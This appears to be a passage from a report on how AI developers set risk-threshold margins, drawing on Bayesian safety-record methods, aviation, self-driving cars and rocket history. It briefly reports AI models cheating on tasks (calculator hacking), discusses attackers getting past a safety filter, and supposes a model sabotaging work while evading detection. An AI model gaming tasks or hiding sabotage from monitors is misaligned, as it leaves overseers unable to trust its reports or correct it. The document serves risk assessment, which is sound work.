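The quality of a test is a better basis than the size of its estimate for deciding when developers need a harder one. They need harder tests if the model solves nearly every task, or if the uncertainty in its score extends past the level that requires safeguards. With a 40-hour limit, Opus 4.6 would have needed a harder test because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, even though its central estimate was well below the limit. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also stopped distinguishing between strong models, so the company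 had to base its low rating for that risk on other evidence. If developers can't build a harder test in time, they can apply the safeguards anyway.

Larger margins also cause more false alarms, which delay useful products and inconvenience legitimate users such as biologists. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 19 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. If a wider margin raises the share of safe models flagged to 30%, the developer wrongly restricts 294 models, 196 more than before, and catches at most one more dangerous model.

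Running a cheap test with a wide margin, then a harder test on the models it flags, reduces the number of false alarms. In the example with 98 false alarms, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 10 of them and still flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models, if the two tests make independent errors. If both tests share a weakness, such as poor elicitation, the second will wrongly clear fewer of the dangerous models that the first flagged, but it won't catch the ones that the first missed.

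Benchmarks may also make models look more useful than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If a government wanted safeguards at a given level of real-world ability but set the limit in benchmark hours, a 33-fold overstatement would trigger the safeguards about 18 months early at the current rate of progress.

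METR's tests of judgement also suggest that benchmark results overstate some abilities. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Neither result shows that the margins are too large. A company needs AI that works reliably, but an attacker may need to succeed only once in many attempts. Success in hacking is also often easy to check, as it is in the programming tasks on which models do best. A developer that wants a smaller margin could test whether amateurs using the model complete realistic parts of an attack, and adjust the limit if benchmark scores turn out to overstate the danger.

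## When a record of safe use justifies a smaller margin

Even the best tests leave some doubt at release about any argument that the risk is very low. Once people use the system, each day without an accident makes it a little more likely that the argument was right, so a developer may be able to justify a smaller margin later.

In the earlier aircraft example, a 1% doubt about a claim of 1 in a billion left a risk of up to about 1 in 100,000 on an early flight. Bishop and colleagues point out that safe flights gradually rule out the worst case that this figure assumes.

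### How safe use lowers doubt

Suppose that the claim is wrong with probability *x*, and that the true probability of failure is then *z* instead of *y*. A system that fails with probability *z* has a (1 − *z*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* demands without a failure. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by its chance of producing the clean record, so the probability of failure on the next demand is

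[(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* *y* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n* *z*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n*]

An assessor who can't estimate *z* can use whichever value gives the highest result. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst result among all the starting beliefs that fit what the assessor has stated. Before any use, the worst *z* is 1. After *n* safe demands, the worst *z* exceeds *y* by only slightly more than 1/*n*, because a much more dangerous system would probably have failed already.

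Bishop and colleagues proved in 2011 that no other beliefs consistent with the assessor's statement give a higher bound. Solving for the worst *z* gives a good approximation:

highest probability of failure ≈ *y* + *c*/*n*

Here *c* depends only on the doubt. It is 0.085 for a doubt of 20%, 0.039 for 10% and 0.0037 for 1%.

In Bishop and colleagues' second example, an assessor has 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000. For the bound to fall to 1 in 10,000, *c*/*n* must fall to 9 in 100,000, which takes about 940 safe demands (they round this to 1,000). The table shows the bound at 20% doubt for this claim, a much lower claim, and the original claim with a fallback argument that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 even if the main argument is wrong.

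| Safe demands | Claim of 1 in 100,000 | Claim of 1 in a billion | Claim of 1 in 100,000 with fallback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The bounds are in failures per 10,000 demands. Claiming 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000 barely speeds up the bound's early fall, and it still takes about 845 safe demands to reach 1 in 10,000. Cutting the doubt from 20% to 2% would reduce that to about 74 demands. In slides on their work, Bishop and colleagues remark that proving a lower claim helps "only in the long run". By contrast, Strigini (2025) explains in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that a fallback limits the initial risk but stops helping once the record is long enough.

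The record affects the margin because *c*/*n* replaces *xh* in the earlier formula. With a doubt of 20%, no fallback and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, no stated estimate is low enough to meet it until after about 845 safe demands. The required margin is 6.4 after 1,000 safe demands, 1.7 after 2,000 and 1.1 after 10,000.

The bound can't fall below *y*, however long the record is, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower values. An assessor who gives some probability to the system having no faults can reach a lower bound, since that probability rises towards 1 as the system handles more demands safely. Giving that probability is easier to defend for a simple protection system than for a language model.

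### Small first fleets

In the aircraft example, bringing the bound down to 2 in a billion would take about 3.7 million safe flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. The paper argues that certification can still be reasonable, because at first regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the next six months. If those fly safely, their record supports a larger fleet for the following six months. Regulators can also ground the fleet while engineers fix a fault, as they did with the Boeing 787, an example from Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance*.

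Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast a fleet can grow. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident that a vehicle's self-driving functions have no dangerous faults, and wants 95% confidence that no accident will happen in a future period. A safe record then supports five times as much future use as past use. If the fleet stays the same size, one safe year covers the next five. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, and one safe year covers only about the next year and a half.

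A record of safe use covers a limited amount of future operation, and a sudden expansion uses it up quickly. In one example, five vehicles run safely for two years, which would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the record covers only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps the cover above 15 months.

The calculation depends heavily on the assessor's confidence before the first trip. To be 99% confident in five times as much future use, the assessor must start out 98% confident. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, objects that relying on accident-free testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and proposes building up the safety case instead. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would accept less confidence at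 release, but only with careful engineering, a strong safety culture and stricter monitoring afterwards. The objection to relying on accident-free testing is strongest when a fault is severe. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, so increasing use in small steps would not have saved the first flight.

A single early accident also destroys confidence in a claim that serious accidents are very rare. If a vehicle really has one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of one in its first 100,000 kilometres is 1 in 1,000, so anyone who sees such an accident should suspect the claimed rate before blaming bad luck.

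### Counting near misses

Monitoring can support a low accident probability sooner if it also records near misses. Suppose that 1 near miss in 100 turns into an accident. By the rule for failure-free tests, 1,000 demands without a near miss support a near-miss probability below 3 in 1,000, and so an accident probability below 3 in 100,000. If monitoring recorded only accidents, it would take 100,000 accident-free demands to support the same claim. This method fails if some accidents happen without a near miss first, or if nobody knows what fraction of near misses become accidents.

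People can also misread near misses as successes rather than warnings, as Shuttle engineers did when flights with damaged seals or foam strikes came back safely.

The level of detail in the record matters too. A log may record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

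### Why rockets become more reliable

The first flights of new rockets fail 45% of the time, according to Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*. Seradata's older count, *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, found that 50% of first flights and 30% of second flights since 1990 had failed. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) reports that 3% of all 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024 failed. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk models tend to miss the early failures because they typically describe a mature vehicle.

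In the curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, total risk halves about every 40 flights, so about a tenth of it remains after 125. The risk from known causes falls much more slowly, halving in about 115 flights for the Shuttle and about 770 for Molniya and Soyuz. Experience mostly removed the unmodelled risk that the margin has to cover.

Rockets became safer because failures exposed flaws and engineers fixed them, whereas in the Bayesian update the system stays the same and the assessor learns that it was probably safe all along. Developers can't rely on failures to expose flaws when a catastrophe must never happen even once, except through near misses.

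NASA (2023) classifies rockets by their flight history. Those with little or no history are high risk, those with a demonstrated reliability of 89% are medium risk, and those with 95% are low risk. These standards are modest compared with the thresholds for catastrophes, since a rocket that is 95% reliable has about an even chance of 14 successes in a row. An older version of NASA's rules counted flights of a "common launch vehicle configuration", so the record did not automatically carry over to a substantially different rocket.

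### Whether the record survives a new model

AI developers change their configurations often. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A new model may have abilities that the old one lacked and so never had a chance to misuse.

Even a small change can remove most of a record's value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving eventually stops helping. The car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

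An old AI model's safety record is harder to apply to a new model, because the new model's greater ability is a reason to think it could be more dangerous. A developer can't assume 90% confidence that the new model is "no worse" and then use the old record to prove it safe.

New conditions of use cause a similar problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates self-driving crash rates for cities where the cars have no local record. Its 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. Giving an AI model access to email, payments or laboratory equipment may change its conditions of use just as much, even without retraining.

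*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence have an expiry date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Nobody has tested whether this improves decisions, but the principle is sensible. For example, after a new model is released, a record of how quickly staff can withdraw a model could still be valid, but a record of the old model's refusals could not.

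### Few attackers and few years

The update also assumes that past demands resemble future ones. Hardly any of the billions of queries that AI companies handle each day are relevant demands, because hardly any come from people who both want to cause a catastrophe and could. If amateurs make 20 serious attempts a year, a year without a catastrophe adds only 20 relevant demands to the record. A small first release to trusted customers may add none.

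Attackers also adapt. Someone who finds a way past a filter can reuse the method and share it, so the chance of failure can jump suddenly. One of Anthropic's filters had a gap for eleven months, and a lack of known misuse during that time would not have shown that the filter worked.

A record of avoiding catastrophe grows only one year at a time, so it lowers the upper bound on the yearly risk slowly. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its models pose practically no risk of catastrophe, but can't limit the risk if it is wrong. Even if the models and their use never changed, it would take about 37 years without a catastrophe for the bound to fall to 1 in 10,000. If the developer could show that the yearly risk was at most 1 in 100 even if it was wrong, the overall bound would start at 1 in 10,000, but ten years without a catastrophe would lower it by only about 10%.

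If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even those years without one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. As with the colliders, anyone alive to check the record will find that people survived, however high the risk was.

### Which AI harms give warnings

Safe use can justify a smaller margin for harms that have frequent, visible and less serious versions. One example is cheating by AI models, which METR found in GPT-5 and OpenAI found in GPT-5.4. At the rate OpenAI measured for calculator hacking, a form of cheating, a million conversations would contain about 350 cases. That is enough to measure the frequency to within about 5% and to check whether a fix worked. But these counts only support claims about cheating, and nobody knows how often a tendency to cheat leads to catastrophe.

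Small and failed cyberattacks provide only partial evidence about large ones. They often leave traces that defenders can study, and some use the same methods as large attacks. But a skilled group may save a new method for its main target.

Biological attacks give much poorer warnings. Someone who fails to make a pathogen at home may leave nothing for the developer to observe. Blocked requests show only the attempts the filter recognized, not whether they would have succeeded without it. The eleven-month gap was a useful warning about Anthropic's safeguards, but it couldn't show how many capable attackers had looked for it.

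Warnings are least reliable when a model hides what it does. Fewer detected cases of sabotage could mean that the model attempts less sabotage or that it has become better at avoiding detection. In the second case, a developer that reduced its margin as detections fell would be reducing it while the danger grew.

When real use produces few warnings, developers can create some of the missing evidence through testing. Suppose they hire skilled people to make 300 separate attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and every attempt fails. If the testers are at least as capable and persistent as real attackers, developers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. At 20 real attempts a year, collecting the same evidence from real use would take 15 years, and any successful attempt during that time could cause a catastrophe.
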